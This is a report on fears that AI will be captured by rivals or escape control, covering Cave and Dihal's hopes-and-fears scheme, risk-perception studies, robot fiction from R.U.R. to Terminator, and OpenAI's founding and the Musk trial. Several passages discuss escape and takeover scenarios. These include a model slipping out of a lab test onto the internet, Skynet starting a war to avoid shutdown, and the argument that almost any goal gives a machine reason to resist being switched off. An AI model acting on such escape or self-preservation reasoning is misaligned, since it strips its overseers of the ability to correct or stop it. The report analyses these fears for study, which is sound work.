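# Fear that AI power will be seized by rivals or escape control: the stories, their influence and the evidence

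## What the fear is and how stories could shape it

People who hope to gain power through artificial intelligence (AI) often fear losing it. A rival might take the technology from them, or the technology might escape human control. Novelists, playwrights and film-makers imagined both long before engineers could build AI. *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (Cave and Dihal, 2019), the best-known attempt to classify these visions, surveyed 300 fictional and nonfictional works and found four hopes, each with a matching fear. The works included the 35 highest-grossing robot films, older fiction still in print, and nonfiction such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, according to *Uncertainties and ambivalence surrounding AI* (Baker, 2024).

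Cave and Dihal pair four hopes about AI with four fears. They pair the hope of a much longer life with the fear of losing one's identity (immortality and inhumanity), and the hope of a life free of work with the fear of becoming redundant (ease and obsolescence). The hope that machines will satisfy every desire is paired with the fear that people will no longer need each other (gratification and alienation). The fourth pair concerns power, with dominance as the hope and uprising as the fear.

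Dominance is the hope that AI will give its owners power over others. A society that has achieved the other hopes, of long life, leisure and pleasure, would also have something to defend, and AI promises better weapons for doing so. *Scary Robots*, by Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, defines uprising as the fear that people's own AI-enabled power will turn on them. The danger would then come from what they built to keep themselves safe.

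For Cave and Dihal, control links the hope of dominance to the fear of an uprising. A country might want an AI to defend it against a faster enemy. A system that waits for an officer's order at every step adds little, so the country lets it spot an attack, choose a reply and carry it out. Each bit of extra discretion makes the system more useful against the enemy, and more dangerous if it ever acts against its owners' wishes. The system gives its owners dominance while they control it, but the same abilities produce an uprising if they lose control. Dihal makes the general point in the summary of a Cambridge lecture, which says that the qualities machines would need to fulfil our hopes also give them the autonomy to choose not to.

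The argument applies more strongly the more a system has to decide for itself. It does not apply to a guided missile, which gives its owner power over others but cannot refuse an order. The two levels of ability that matter most are artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence. AGI is AI that does most intellectual work at least as well as people. The philosophers Price and Vold describe it as human-level performance "on the full range of tasks that we ourselves can tackle". Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any person at almost every intellectual task. The mathematician I. J. Good explained in 1965 how machines might become superintelligent. Designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that was better than people at all such work could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Wilks (2019) quotes the passage in a lecture, including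 Good's proviso that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Dihal has also suggested that uprising stories have little to do with machines. In a chapter quoted by a reviewer for Reviews in History, Dihal writes that they "reflect much older accounts of intelligent people being used as tools". If so, the stories are poor evidence about what an AI would do. They could still turn out to be right, since an idea's origin does not determine whether it is true.

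### Capture and escape

The owners of an AI can lose it to a rival as well as in an uprising. The most capable models come from a few companies, called frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A lab's most valuable possession is its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with the weights and enough computers can run the model. The weights are stored as a very large file, so a thief can copy them and leave the original in place, and the owner may not notice.

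Capture happens when a rival gets hold of an AI capability that another group built, through theft, copying or seizure. For example, a foreign intelligence service might bribe an engineer to copy a model's weights, then run the model in its own data centre. Escape happens when an AI system acts outside the control of the people who run it. For example, a model given a task inside a lab's closed test might find an unguarded connection to the internet and go on working there after staff have tried to stop it. A captured AI may be fully under its new owners' control, whereas nobody controls an escaped one, at least for a time.

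Cave and Dihal's scheme doesn't name capture separately, but the fear follows from it, because each group has reason to fear another group's dominance. A rival who built an equally strong AI first would pose much the same threat without stealing anything, which is why people so often discuss capture and a race together.

The two fears tend to lead to opposite actions. Someone who mainly fears capture wants to finish before the rival does and to tell outsiders as little as possible, because published research, foreign staff and visiting inspectors all look like possible leaks. Someone who mainly fears escape wants more time for testing, some of it done by people with no stake in the product. A lab might have to decide, for example, whether to let an outside team spend three months examining an unreleased model. A manager worried about capture would see a three-month delay and another way for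 the weights to leak, while a manager worried about escape would see the best chance of finding a fault before it does any harm.

The two fears can support the same actions. Strong security for a model's weights keeps thieves out and would also make it harder for the model to copy itself elsewhere. People who fear escape can also still argue for speed if they assume that their own group is careful and the rival is reckless. That assumption deserves suspicion because every competitor can make it.

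Some scholars distrust the escape story. *Beyond control* (Hipólito and Podosky, 2025) argues that talk of AI as "out of control" gets in the way of discussing how people can govern it. *AIgemony* (Bahrami, 2025) warns that theories in which humans lose their dominance may draw attention away from the concrete influence of powerful actors. Neither objection shows that escape is unlikely. Bahrami's worry also seems to apply to the capture story, because a company that warns of foreign theft is directing attention away from itself.

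### Stories from other countries

The main objection to Cave and Dihal's scheme is that the works they studied are mostly Western and in English, a limit that Cave and colleagues acknowledge. A pairing in the scheme might therefore reflect Hollywood conventions rather than human hopes in general.

Bode, Huelss and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-cultural narratives of weaponised artificial intelligence*, adapted four of the eight categories to AI weapons and asked about 500 people in each of France, India, Japan and the United States about them. Dominance was the best-known story in all four countries, and the one that most respondents said had influenced their thinking. Uprising came next, except in Japan, where it had little influence and 34 percent of respondents said that none of the stories had affected them, compared with 9 percent in India. More than a quarter of the Indian respondents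 volunteered films or other works, such as the Tamil film *Enthiran*, although several of these resemble the English-language uprising plot. Some Japanese respondents objected to war itself rather than to the machines.

In their free-text answers, many Americans worried about AI in the hands of the wrong people, a theme that the researchers labelled "malice" and that none of the eight categories covers. French respondents raised it too, and one thought misuse almost certain given a few "power-hungry people". This worry is close to the fear of capture, and respondents raised it unprompted.

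So the dominance and uprising stories are found across countries, though unevenly. It is less clear how much this proves, because the survey described each story to people before asking whether they knew it, and Bode and colleagues present their results as an interpretation of about 2,000 answers, with no statistical tests. Exported stories could explain a good part of the overlap. In Research Comms' *Interview with AI expert, Dr Kanta Dihal*, Dihal says that Hollywood's stories reach other parts of the world along with the technology. Cave and Dihal have since looked beyond these countries in a project that ran from 2018 to 2022 and was partly funded by DeepMind. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, Cave's institute at Cambridge, describes the resulting book, *Imagining AI*, as 25 chapters that each cover a region or culture. The four-country survey included no Chinese respondents,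 which is its most awkward gap for studying fears about a race with China.

### How people judge a danger

Risk perception is how likely and how bad people judge a danger to be, which can differ greatly from how large the danger is. Nuclear power is the classic example. In *Rating the Risks*, the psychologist Paul Slovic and colleagues asked lay people and experts to rate the risk of 30 activities and technologies. Students and members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, rated nuclear power the riskiest, while experts thought it much less risky. The experts' ratings followed annual deaths so closely that the experts seem to have equated risk with deaths. Lay ratings followed deaths only loosely.

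Lay people responded to other features of a hazard. The researchers could predict the ratings of those two groups almost perfectly from how much dread a hazard aroused, how likely a mishap was to kill, and how many deaths people expected in a normal year and in a disastrous one. For nuclear power, the deaths expected in a disastrous year contributed most to the ratings. Almost 40 percent of respondents gave answers that implied more than 10,000 deaths in such a year, whereas the official Reactor Safety Study estimated 3,300 prompt deaths in the worst credible accident. People also saw the risks of nuclear power as involuntary, unfamiliar and uncontrollable.

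Escape fits that description well. Hardly anyone outside a lab chooses to run the risk, few people have seen anything like it, and it is by definition a loss of control. AI was not among the 30 items, so this is an inference from the nuclear results. Capture is more familiar, because everyone has heard of spies and stolen secrets, so it may arouse less dread even where it is more likely than escape.

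Memory, as well as dread, affects how people judge risk. In the 1970s, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed that people judge how likely something is partly by how easily an example comes to mind, a mental shortcut they called the availability heuristic. Many people remember a film of an AI takeover, though nobody remembers a real one. But a scene people know to be invented may not influence their judgment as much as a real accident would.

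Slovic's group later proposed another short cut, the affect heuristic, in which people judge both the risks and the benefits of a thing by their overall good or bad feeling about it. *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues, 2000) starts from the observation that people judge riskier things to be less beneficial. The more they like something, the safer and more useful it seems to them. In reality, risk and benefit should tend to rise together, because people would ban anything both dangerous and useless.

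To test whether feeling was responsible, the researchers gave some of their 54 Australian students only about five seconds per rating, which left little time to reason. The average correlation between an item's risk and benefit ratings was −0.37 for the hurried students and −0.12 for the rest. In another experiment, more than 200 American students read short texts about either the risks or the benefits of a technology. A paragraph on the good safety record of nuclear power lowered its average risk rating from 7.48 to 6.61 on a ten-point scale and raised its benefit rating from 5.25 to 6.02, although the paragraph didn't mention benefits.

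The texts moved the rating they targeted in the intended direction in only half of the trials, and in that half the other rating changed as predicted 45 percent of the time. Still, if AI works like nuclear power here, a frightening story could make people think AI is less useful without mentioning its usefulness, and an enthusiastic one could make them feel safer. Slovic, Peters and colleagues (2005), in *Affect, Risk, and Decision Making*, call this quick response "risk as feelings", in contrast to "risk as analysis", which relies on logic and evidence.

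None of this means that public fear of AI is mistaken. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) set out to explain why risks that experts rate as minor often cause strong public concern and large economic effects. That comparison requires a technical estimate of the risk. Estimates exist for motorcycles because deaths have been counted, but there is no such count for the capture or escape of a superintelligence, and experts disagree widely. Evidence that a story raised people's fear therefore doesn't show whether it made their view of the risk more or less accurate.

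### From a story to a decision

Cave and Dihal argue that perceptions of AI can influence how people develop, deploy and regulate it, even when those perceptions are far from what the technology can do. Their reason, which Baker quotes, is that portrayals "create a backdrop of assumptions and expectations" against which people judge the real technology. That is plausible in general, but a particular story influenced a particular policy in this way only if it reached people with some say in the policy, changed their estimate of the risk, and so changed a decision.

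A story's reach is the easiest to show, from ticket sales or from surveys such as the one Cave and Dihal ran in Britain with Kate Coughlan of the BBC. But a memo that a dozen officials read may have more influence than a film that millions saw.

It is harder to show that stories change people's estimates. In 2024 Bode and colleagues wrote that researchers still knew relatively little about whether AI stories influence public perceptions. In their own survey, 57 percent of Indian respondents and 51 percent of American respondents said that portrayals of AI weapons had influenced their thinking on regulation. But people can't reliably report what changed their minds, and Bode and colleagues concede that such questions demand a lot of introspection.

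It is better to measure opinion before and after an event. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on the audience of a talk and discussion at Harvard about existential risk, the danger of human extinction or a comparable permanent disaster. The audience's median estimate of that risk, if AI development continues unimpeded, rose from 50 to 70 percent, and people who knew less about the subject beforehand shifted more. The audience had come to hear about AI risk, though, and answered at the event, so the results cannot show how long the change lasted.

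Most claims of influence are probably weakest at the link from estimate to decision. A minister may quote a film to defend a policy chosen for other reasons, and a company may repeat a fear because the remedy suits its business. In both cases the story did not drive the decision, so it matters whether the story came before the decision, what the people involved said in private at the time, and whether others who had never heard the story decided the same way.

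This report checks the influence of these stories in seven cases: the robots and computers of stage and film, the founding of OpenAI, the race between the United States and China, the scenario *AI 2027*, warnings of coups carried out with AI, the alleged copying of American models by Chinese companies, and a break-in by OpenAI's agents in July 2026. Each case covers who told the story, how well founded it was given what people could know at the time, what decisions it changed, and what its critics and defenders say.

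## Machines that turn on their owners: from R.U.R. to WarGames

Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* opened in Czechoslovakia in January 1921 and was available in thirty languages by 1923. It gave English the word "robot", from *robota*, a Slavonic term for forced labour. Goode (2018), in *Life, but not as we know it*, counts the play as the first science fiction story about a rebellion of machines. By that count, it is also the first in which the hope that Cave and Dihal call dominance ends in an uprising.

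The company in the play, Rossum's Universal Robots, has an island factory that makes artificial workers from a synthetic living material. Manufacturers buy them because they are cheap and want nothing, and governments then buy them as soldiers. Helena, the general manager's wife, pities the robots and persuades the firm's physiologist to make some of them more like people. These robots come to despise their weaker masters and lead a revolt that leaves one human alive, a builder they spare because he works with his hands as they do. While the manager still believes the revolt will fail, he plans to open a factory in every country and make robots of different colours and languages, so that they will hate each other and never unite again.

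In *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), adapted from a 1966 novel by D. F. Jones, the American president hands the nuclear arsenal to a computer that his government has built inside a mountain, because it will answer an attack faster than people can and without fear or anger. Its designer, Charles Forbin, has sealed it so that neither enemies nor its owners can reach it. Colossus detects a Soviet counterpart called Guardian, and the two computers demand a connection and develop a shared language that neither side's scientists can follow. When the leaders cut the line, the machines fire missiles until the leaders restore it. Colossus, which was built to prevent war, finally announces that it will end war by governing the world.

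In *WarGames* (1983), a drill shows the American military that many missile officers will not turn their keys when ordered to, so the generals replace them with a computer that simulates nuclear wars and can launch the missiles itself. A teenager looking for unreleased video games dials into the computer and starts what he thinks is one of them. The computer keeps playing after he hangs up. It shows commanders a Soviet attack that is not happening and starts working out the launch codes.

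The plot was partly inspired by General James Hartinger, whom the screenwriters, Lawrence Lasker and Walter Parkes, met on a visit to the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), which watches for missile attacks. In MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie ‘WarGames’ Inspired Ronald Reagan’s Cybersecurity*, Lasker remembers Hartinger complaining that the Defense Department kept pressing him to speed things up by taking humans "out of the loop". In all three stories, the owners gain their advantage by removing humans in this way, which leaves nobody in place to stop the machine.

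### President Reagan's question

*WarGames* reached the White House through a family friendship. When Lasker was a boy, Ronald and Nancy Reagan often came to dinner at his parents' home. Shortly before the film opened, Lasker called Nancy Reagan's office and arranged a screening at Camp David, which took place on Saturday 4 June 1983, the day after the release.

*‘WarGames’ and Cybersecurity’s Debt to a Hollywood Hack*, by the journalist Fred Kaplan (2016), describes what happened next, based on interviews with participants and documents from the Reagan Library. The following Wednesday, Reagan met his national security advisers and sixteen members of Congress to discuss nuclear arms talks. He put down his notes, asked whether anyone had seen the film, and described the plot in detail while some lawmakers suppressed smiles. He then asked General John Vessey, the country's most senior military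 officer, "Could something like this really happen?" A week later, Vessey told him that the problem was much worse than Reagan thought.

Vessey had passed the question to Donald Latham, the Pentagon official responsible for dealings with the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. According to Kaplan's *Dark Territory*, the answer came so fast because Latham had worked at the NSA and knew how deeply it had broken into Soviet communications. That success had already led some analysts there to conclude that the Soviet Union could do the same to the United States.

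U.S. Cyber Command's *CYBER 101* (2022) gives a different version of the Pentagon's answer, in which something eerily similar had already happened in 1979. This is presumably the false alarm of November that year, when a simulated Soviet attack from a training exercise appeared on NORAD's live warning screens. Nobody had broken in, so the danger in this version was a machine presenting a simulation as real, rather than an intruder as in Kaplan's.

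The policy that followed dealt with intruders. Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 145 (NSDD-145), which Latham had drafted, on 17 September 1984. The directive, *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (White House, 1984), described government computers and communications as highly open to interception and unauthorised access, using technology that foreign nations already used extensively and that terrorists and criminals could also use. Agencies had to secure every system that handled classified information and protect other sensitive systems in proportion to the threat. The director of the NSA became "national manager", with authority to approve all security standards and equipment for these systems.

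The declassified text of the directive does not address whether a computer should control weapons. It also contains no measure to put more humans in the loop, although David Scott Lewis, a hacker on whom the screenwriters partly modelled their hero, credits the film with doing so in MEL Magazine's history. Reagan's officials acted on the film's threat of an outsider getting into the machine, which is close to the fear of capture, but not on the threat of the machine carrying on by itself.

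### What was already under way

Kaplan describes the best-documented case of a film about a runaway machine influencing policy, so it is useful for checking each step from the film to the policy decision.

Weinberg, a press aide who was at the screening, confirms that Reagan saw the film and later raised it with members of Congress. It is also fairly clear that Reagan's estimate of the risk changed, though only partly because of the film. The film led him to ask about the problem, and Vessey's answer gave him a reason to worry that a film could not provide. Latham had known about the problem for years, so his estimate didn't need to change.

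The link to the decision is much weaker, because the Pentagon had been working on computer security since the 1960s. In 1967 Willis Ware, a computer scientist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute close to the military, warned that anyone who got into one part of a shared network could get into the rest. Ware (1987), in *Computer Security Policy Issues*, describes a classified Pentagon study in 1970, government-funded attempts to break into its own systems in the following years, and a Defense Department initiative in 1977. This history doesn't support Kaplan's claim that Ware's warnings "went unheeded for decades". A centre for testing the security of computers opened at the NSA in January 1981 and was formally chartered in October 1982, eight months before Reagan saw the film.

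Ware does not mention *WarGames* in that history, although he knew both the film and the policy from the inside. Lasker and Parkes had asked him around 1980 whether a teenager could really dial into a military computer. He told them that some NORAD officers wanted to work from home at weekends and left a connection open, so anyone who found the right number could get in. He can hardly have forgotten the film, but he may have thought it out of place in a talk to security professionals.

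Documents from the time are more reliable than memories. An early draft of the directive, *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983), survives with a CIA cover note dated 7 September 1983. According to the note, a member of the National Security Council staff had convened a small group to rewrite a 1977 directive on protecting telecommunications. The group first met on 29 August, less than three months after Reagan's question, and worked from an NSA draft. Neither the early draft nor the final directive mentions the film.

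That timing fits Kaplan's account, but it would also fit a routine revision of a six-year-old policy. The strongest evidence for Kaplan's account is the remark in the cover note that adding computers "significantly changes" the scope of the old directive, because computers were what Reagan had asked about. But the NSA had opened its computer security centre two years earlier and had its own reasons to want them included. The film probably made Reagan ready to sign a broader policy that some officials already wanted. Without it, a similar directive might well have come later or carried less authority.

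The directive also gave new power to the NSA, the agency with the strongest grounds for alarm. Jack Brooks, a Texas congressman and defender of civil liberties, objected to an intelligence service supervising the computers of ordinary Americans. Kaplan writes that Latham's wording would have put every computer in the country, including personal ones, under the NSA's watch. That seems too strong, because the White House text says only that the government should encourage, advise and, where appropriate, assist private owners. Ware points out that nothing in it was compulsory for them. In Ware's view, officials who interpreted the directive too broadly created the impression that it applied to business.

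Under the directive, the Systems Security Steering Group's *National Policy on Protection of Sensitive, but Unclassified Information* (1986) extended protection to federal information that was not secret. Congress then passed the Computer Security Act of 1987, which gave the National Bureau of Standards, a civilian body, a larger role and reduced the NSA's. Within four years, fear of foreign intruders had led to a dispute about whether the government's own security agencies were gaining too much control.

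Kevin Bankston, a technology and privacy lawyer, says in MEL Magazine's history that members of Congress watched clips from *WarGames* at hearings on the first federal laws against hacking, and that one description of the film presented it as a realistic picture of the threat. Those provisions led to the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, still the main American law against hacking. Lawmakers were also responding to a real case. In the summer of 1983 the FBI caught the 414s, a group of young hackers from Milwaukee who had broken into dozens of computers, including one at the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory.

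Weinberg rejects the larger claim that films shaped Reagan's policy on nuclear weapons or the Soviet Union, and says Reagan had formed his views on both long before the Camp David screenings. A loyal former aide might be expected to say this, but it fits the record, which links *WarGames* to computer security and not to any larger policy.

### The dispute over the Terminator

A year after *WarGames*, *The Terminator* (1984) introduced the most famous image of a machine uprising, a metal skeleton with glowing red eyes. The skeleton serves Skynet, a defence computer that is trying to exterminate humanity. Goode notes that journalists writing sensational reports use Skynet to represent the danger of advanced AI, while those writing sober ones use it to mock people who have supposedly fallen for science fiction.

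Many AI researchers dislike both uses. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who takes seriously the risk of losing control of AI, said in a 2021 BBC Reith Lecture that he had tried and failed to stop journalists from illustrating articles on autonomous weapons with the Terminator. The picture makes existing weapons look like fantasy and suggests that the danger starts when a machine becomes conscious and begins to hate people.

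The physicist Stephen Hawking gave the best-known reply to that second idea in a 2015 question session on Reddit. A teacher of AI told him that classes kept turning into "the Terminator conversation". Hawking answered that "the real risk with AI isn't malice but competence". A superintelligent system would be extremely good at reaching its goals, he said, and people would be in trouble if those goals conflicted with theirs. He compared this to someone building a hydroelectric dam, who may flood an anthill without having anything against ants.

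By that standard, *R.U.R.* is one of the misleading stories, because its robots rebel out of contempt. Colossus is much closer to Hawking's worry, because it pursues the goal it was built for by means its builders would never have accepted. The computer in *WarGames* is also dangerous without bearing a grudge, because it cannot tell a game from a war.

Even Skynet is less hateful than its image suggests. In Terminator 2 (1991), it starts a nuclear war when its operators try to switch it off. That step in the plot doesn't depend on hatred. Almost any goal gives a machine some reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't reach the goal afterwards. The film therefore contains a sound worry, but it isn't evidence that real systems would behave this way, which has to be judged by argument and experiment.

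Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, is more hostile to such borrowing. Grba argues that science fiction can supply metaphors and thought experiments but not valid forecasts, because writers shape it as drama for a popular audience. Grba is also concerned about how science fiction affects the people who build AI. Several generations of scientists and engineers have drawn ideas from it, and some universities use it to teach computer science. In Grba's view, it can give certain ideas undeserved standing and disadvantage the alternatives.

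Grba extends this criticism to Bostrom's nonfiction book *Superintelligence*, objecting that there is no reason to expect software with a fixed goal to adopt domination as its ultimate goal. This is a fair reply to stories about machines that crave power, but it does not answer Hawking, whose argument requires only that control over people would be useful for some other purpose, as it was for Colossus. Grba also writes that speculation about AI stirs political debate around the world, but the essay is a critical overview and, unlike Kaplan's account, does not try to trace a signed decision back to a story.

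*Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), by Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz, analysed thirty years of *New York Times* coverage and found that discussion of AI was consistently more optimistic than pessimistic, although worry about losing control of it had grown in recent years. This counts against the idea that the press mainly spreads fear. But the study did not track mentions of films, so it cannot show how much of the growing worry came from Hollywood.

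Goode partly defends frightening stories. He argues that knowledge alone doesn't get the public to engage with a subject as technical as AI, and that people also need "evocative stories" to draw them into the debate. But he accepts that mainstream science fiction has encouraged a narrow choice between technology that serves us and technology that enslaves us. That choice leaves out machines that serve some people against others, like the robots that governments buy in *R.U.R.*

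Some scientists use films in this way on purpose. David Kirby, who studies scientists' work as film consultants, calls it the "WarGames effect" when an expert helps put a frightening future on screen so that people will act to prevent it. Kirby says in MEL Magazine's history that advisers on the asteroid films *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon* hoped to reduce the "giggle factor" that kept people from taking the danger seriously. Officials who did take asteroids or Ware's open telephone lines seriously could check whether the danger was real. Vessey needed a week to find out whether someone could break into a military computer, but no general could have found out that quickly whether a superintelligence would obey its owners.

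## The founding of OpenAI and the fear of an AI dictatorship

On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX. Altman thought it was almost definitely impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. In that case, he wrote, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit. Musk thought this was probably worth a conversation, and in December they launched OpenAI.

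Google was the obvious rival because it had bought DeepMind the year before. Demis Hassabis had co-founded the London lab in 2010 and still ran it. Musk and Altman worried less about a machine disobeying its owners, as in *Colossus*, than about who would own it.

The founders' emails became public because Musk later sued. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* arranges them by date, combining court documents with messages that OpenAI published in its defence. Both sides had reasons to be selective. *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (OpenAI, 2024) summarises a plan under which Musk would "unequivocally have initial control of the company". The summary omits the end of Musk's sentence, "but this will change quickly", although the post reproduces the whole email further down. In another post, *The truth Elon left out*, OpenAI accuses Musk of cherry-picking from the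 private journal of Greg Brockman, a co-founder. The founders also settled many things by phone. The emails are therefore good evidence of what they told each other, but weaker evidence of why they acted.

### A rival to Google

Altman's first plan, in June 2015, was to build the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment", because a future with distributed power seemed the safest. A foundation would own the technology and use it for the good of the world. Five people would decide what that meant when it wasn't obvious: Altman, Musk, Bill Gates, and the technology billionaires Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz. Musk agreed to everything. The plan would have given control to five rich men rather than one company, which is an improvement, but a smaller one than the phrase "individual empowerment" suggests.

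Fear of Google explains why the founders wanted a new lab, but the lab did not have to be a nonprofit. In November Musk suggested an ordinary company with a nonprofit alongside it. The nonprofit form helped with recruitment. On launch day Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to OpenAI's new staff, and he told Musk that the staff felt DeepMind did not have "do the right thing" on its side. The next day OpenAI also raised the founding team's salaries from $175,000 to $275,000.

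The promise of openness came from the same fear. In answers he drafted for a fact checker at *Wired*, Brockman wrote that if many AI agents had about the same capabilities, they could keep any one bad actor in check. Publishing research would help bring that about.

In January 2016 Hassabis wrote to Musk that open-sourcing AI was no panacea for safety and might increase the danger. The archive hides the sender's name, but The Verge's *Google's AI architect lived rent-free in Elon Musk's head* (2026) identifies him. Hassabis pointed Musk to a blog post, and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's leading scientist, summarised its argument for the others. The argument was that if AI at some point improves very suddenly, and a safe AI is harder to build than an unsafe one, then publishing everything makes it easy for someone unscrupulous with enough hardware to build the unsafe one.

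Sutskever largely accepted the point. He wrote that it would make sense to be less open as OpenAI got closer to building AI, and that "open" meant everyone should benefit from the finished technology. He thought sharing everything was still right for the time being because it attracted researchers. Musk replied "Yup". Less than a month after the launch, the founders already regarded open research as temporary. They were partly public about this, since Brockman also told *Wired* that OpenAI might hold back a dangerous technology.

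### Money and computing power

Fear of Google also made it harder for OpenAI to remain a small, open nonprofit. Before the launch, Musk insisted on announcing a $1 billion commitment because he thought $100 million would sound hopeless compared with what Google or Facebook were spending. In February 2016 Brockman asked him how much to offer new recruits. Musk told him to do whatever it took, because otherwise DeepMind would beat them. He wrote that "Deepmind is causing me extreme mental stress" and that a DeepMind victory would be really bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

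Some months later, according to The Verge, Musk told colleagues at his brain-implant company, Neuralink, that making OpenAI a nonprofit might have been the wrong move because it lacked urgency. The founders had chosen that structure to protect against a powerful owner, but Musk was now judging it by how quickly OpenAI could catch up with such an owner.

In 2017 Sutskever reported that a competitive lab needed a computing cluster 10 to 100 times larger than before. Researchers had learned to combine hundreds of processors in one big experiment, so money now bought results directly. OpenAI had 600 graphics processors, the chips used to train AI, and he wanted 5,000 as soon as possible. He estimated that Google Brain, Google's other AI lab, had about 100,000. That July Musk forwarded an article about China's plans for AI, warned that the Chinese would do whatever it took to obtain OpenAI's work,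 and said this was perhaps "another reason to change course".

By then Musk, Brockman and Sutskever all doubted that a nonprofit could raise enough money. The cost of computing would have been a problem for any lab with OpenAI's ambitions, but a lab willing to come second could have waited for chips to get cheaper. OpenAI's founders thought they couldn't wait, partly because they feared Google.

### The quarrel over control

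In August 2017 an OpenAI program beat top professionals at a one-against-one version of the video game Dota 2, and Musk said it was time for the next step. The founders began negotiating over a for-profit company. Musk wanted to be its chief executive and, according to a message from Brockman, seemed unwilling to compromise on owning 50 to 60 percent of the shares. He proposed to appoint four directors himself and give the other founders three seats. His influence would fall to about a quarter if the board grew to sixteen members.

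Sutskever and Brockman nearly accepted. But on 20 September they sent Musk and Altman an email titled "Honest Thoughts", in which they admitted that they had been careless about what control of the company would mean for the world. Musk had told them he did not want to control the final AGI, but he had also said that he needed to be chief executive, a job he hated, so that everyone would know who was in charge. They feared that once the company made real progress he would keep absolute control, even if he did not yet intend to.

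Musk had argued that the others could always leave. They answered that this would be no protection, because a company on track to AGI would matter more than any individual in it. They also appealed to his own fear, writing, "You are concerned that Demis could create an AGI dictatorship. So do we." They concluded that it was a bad idea to build "a structure where you could become a dictator if you chose to", especially when they could build a different one.

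This argument is stronger than Musk's complaint about DeepMind because it doesn't depend on anyone's character. It would apply to Musk even if he were entirely sincere, and to Altman too. In the same email, Sutskever and Brockman asked Altman why the chief executive's title mattered so much to him and how AGI connected with his political goals. They also admitted that the prospect of valuable shares had kept them from raising the question of control earlier.

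Musk replied nine minutes later that this was "the final straw" and that he would stop funding OpenAI until they firmly committed to staying. The for-profit plan collapsed. In January 2018 he told them OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google". Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI co-founder then at Tesla, agreed that OpenAI could not raise enough money, and added that its open research might be helping Google for free. He suggested attaching OpenAI to Tesla and funding it from car sales. OpenAI's staff refused, and Musk left the board in February. OpenAI said at the time that he was leaving to avoid a conflict with his work at Tesla, an explanation that The Decoder's *Elon Musk vs. OpenAI is "beyond any HBO show"* (2024) calls "highly sanitized".

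The fear and the need for money remained after he left. OpenAI's Charter, a statement of principles from April 2018, warned of a race that would leave no time for safety. OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to AGI first, it would stop competing and help that project. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. This promise is weak because OpenAI decides which rivals are value-aligned, and it was founded on distrust of its main rival.

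In March 2019 OpenAI announced a "capped-profit" company controlled by the nonprofit. The first investors could earn up to 100 times their money, and the nonprofit would own anything beyond that. The comparison with DeepMind remained useful for raising money. In October 2020 Altman wrote that OpenAI could not "hold a candle to DeepMind" unless it had many billions of dollars, according to Internal Tech Emails, which collects documents from court cases.

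### Was the fear of DeepMind justified?

Google's lead was real. Karpathy noted in January 2018 that Google had submitted 83 papers to a leading AI conference, compared with 20 to 30 from each of the top universities. Microsoft's head, Satya Nadella, agreed in pre-trial testimony that Google had been by far the dominant company in the field around 2015, according to PC Gamer's *Elon Musk, Sam Altman and the world's billionaires are terrified*.

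There is much less evidence that Hassabis wanted to rule anything. The released emails contain the claim but quote no plan or statement of his. According to a review of *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's book about Hassabis, he hoped to manage the risks of powerful AI by gathering the best developers in a single team, which may be where the suspicion about him came from. With nobody to race against, the team could take its time. But whoever controlled it would have no rival to restrain them, so Musk's worry had some basis even if Hassabis's motives were good. Altman's proposal was also for a Manhattan Project, but with different people in charge.

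Mallaby writes that Hassabis felt betrayed because he had invited Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman to a meeting of DeepMind's safety board in good faith, and they had used what they heard there. Nando de Freitas, who reported to Hassabis, makes the same complaint. According to The Decoder, he wrote on X that most of what the emails say about DeepMind is "absolute rubbish", that its people "were simply scientists", and that Musk especially had abused their openness. De Freitas is not a neutral source, but he was at DeepMind at the time.

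Later events also make Hassabis an unlikely dictator. In August 2026 Alphabet, Google's parent company, moved him from head of DeepMind to chief scientist, according to eNCA's *Google-parent Alphabet shakes up AI division* (2026). A Google spokesperson called it an expanded role. Three DeepMind engineers told Fortune (2026) that it was part of a shift of power to Google's headquarters in California, and that the lab was losing some independence. Altman's original worry about Google's ownership of DeepMind was more justified than Musk's fixation on Hassabis.

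### The trial

Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in 2024, and the case reached a jury in Oakland, California, in late April 2026. He claimed that they had broken a charitable trust by moving the nonprofit's staff and intellectual property into a business and enriching themselves, and that Microsoft had helped them. Musk had given OpenAI $38 million. He wanted up to $150 billion returned to its nonprofit, Altman and Brockman removed, and the for-profit company dismantled. According to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI's lawyers replied that Musk had himself supported a for-profit, that his donations came without conditions, and that he was trying to hurt a competitor.

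Musk testified that OpenAI grew out of a 2015 conversation with Larry Page, a founder of Google. Page had predicted that AI would bring utopia and, when Musk raised the risks, called him a "specieist" for favouring humans over digital life. "The reason OpenAI exists is because Larry Page called me a 'specieist,'" Musk said, according to *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026). He told the jury that AI could kill everyone and that he wanted a *Star Trek* outcome rather than a *Terminator* one.

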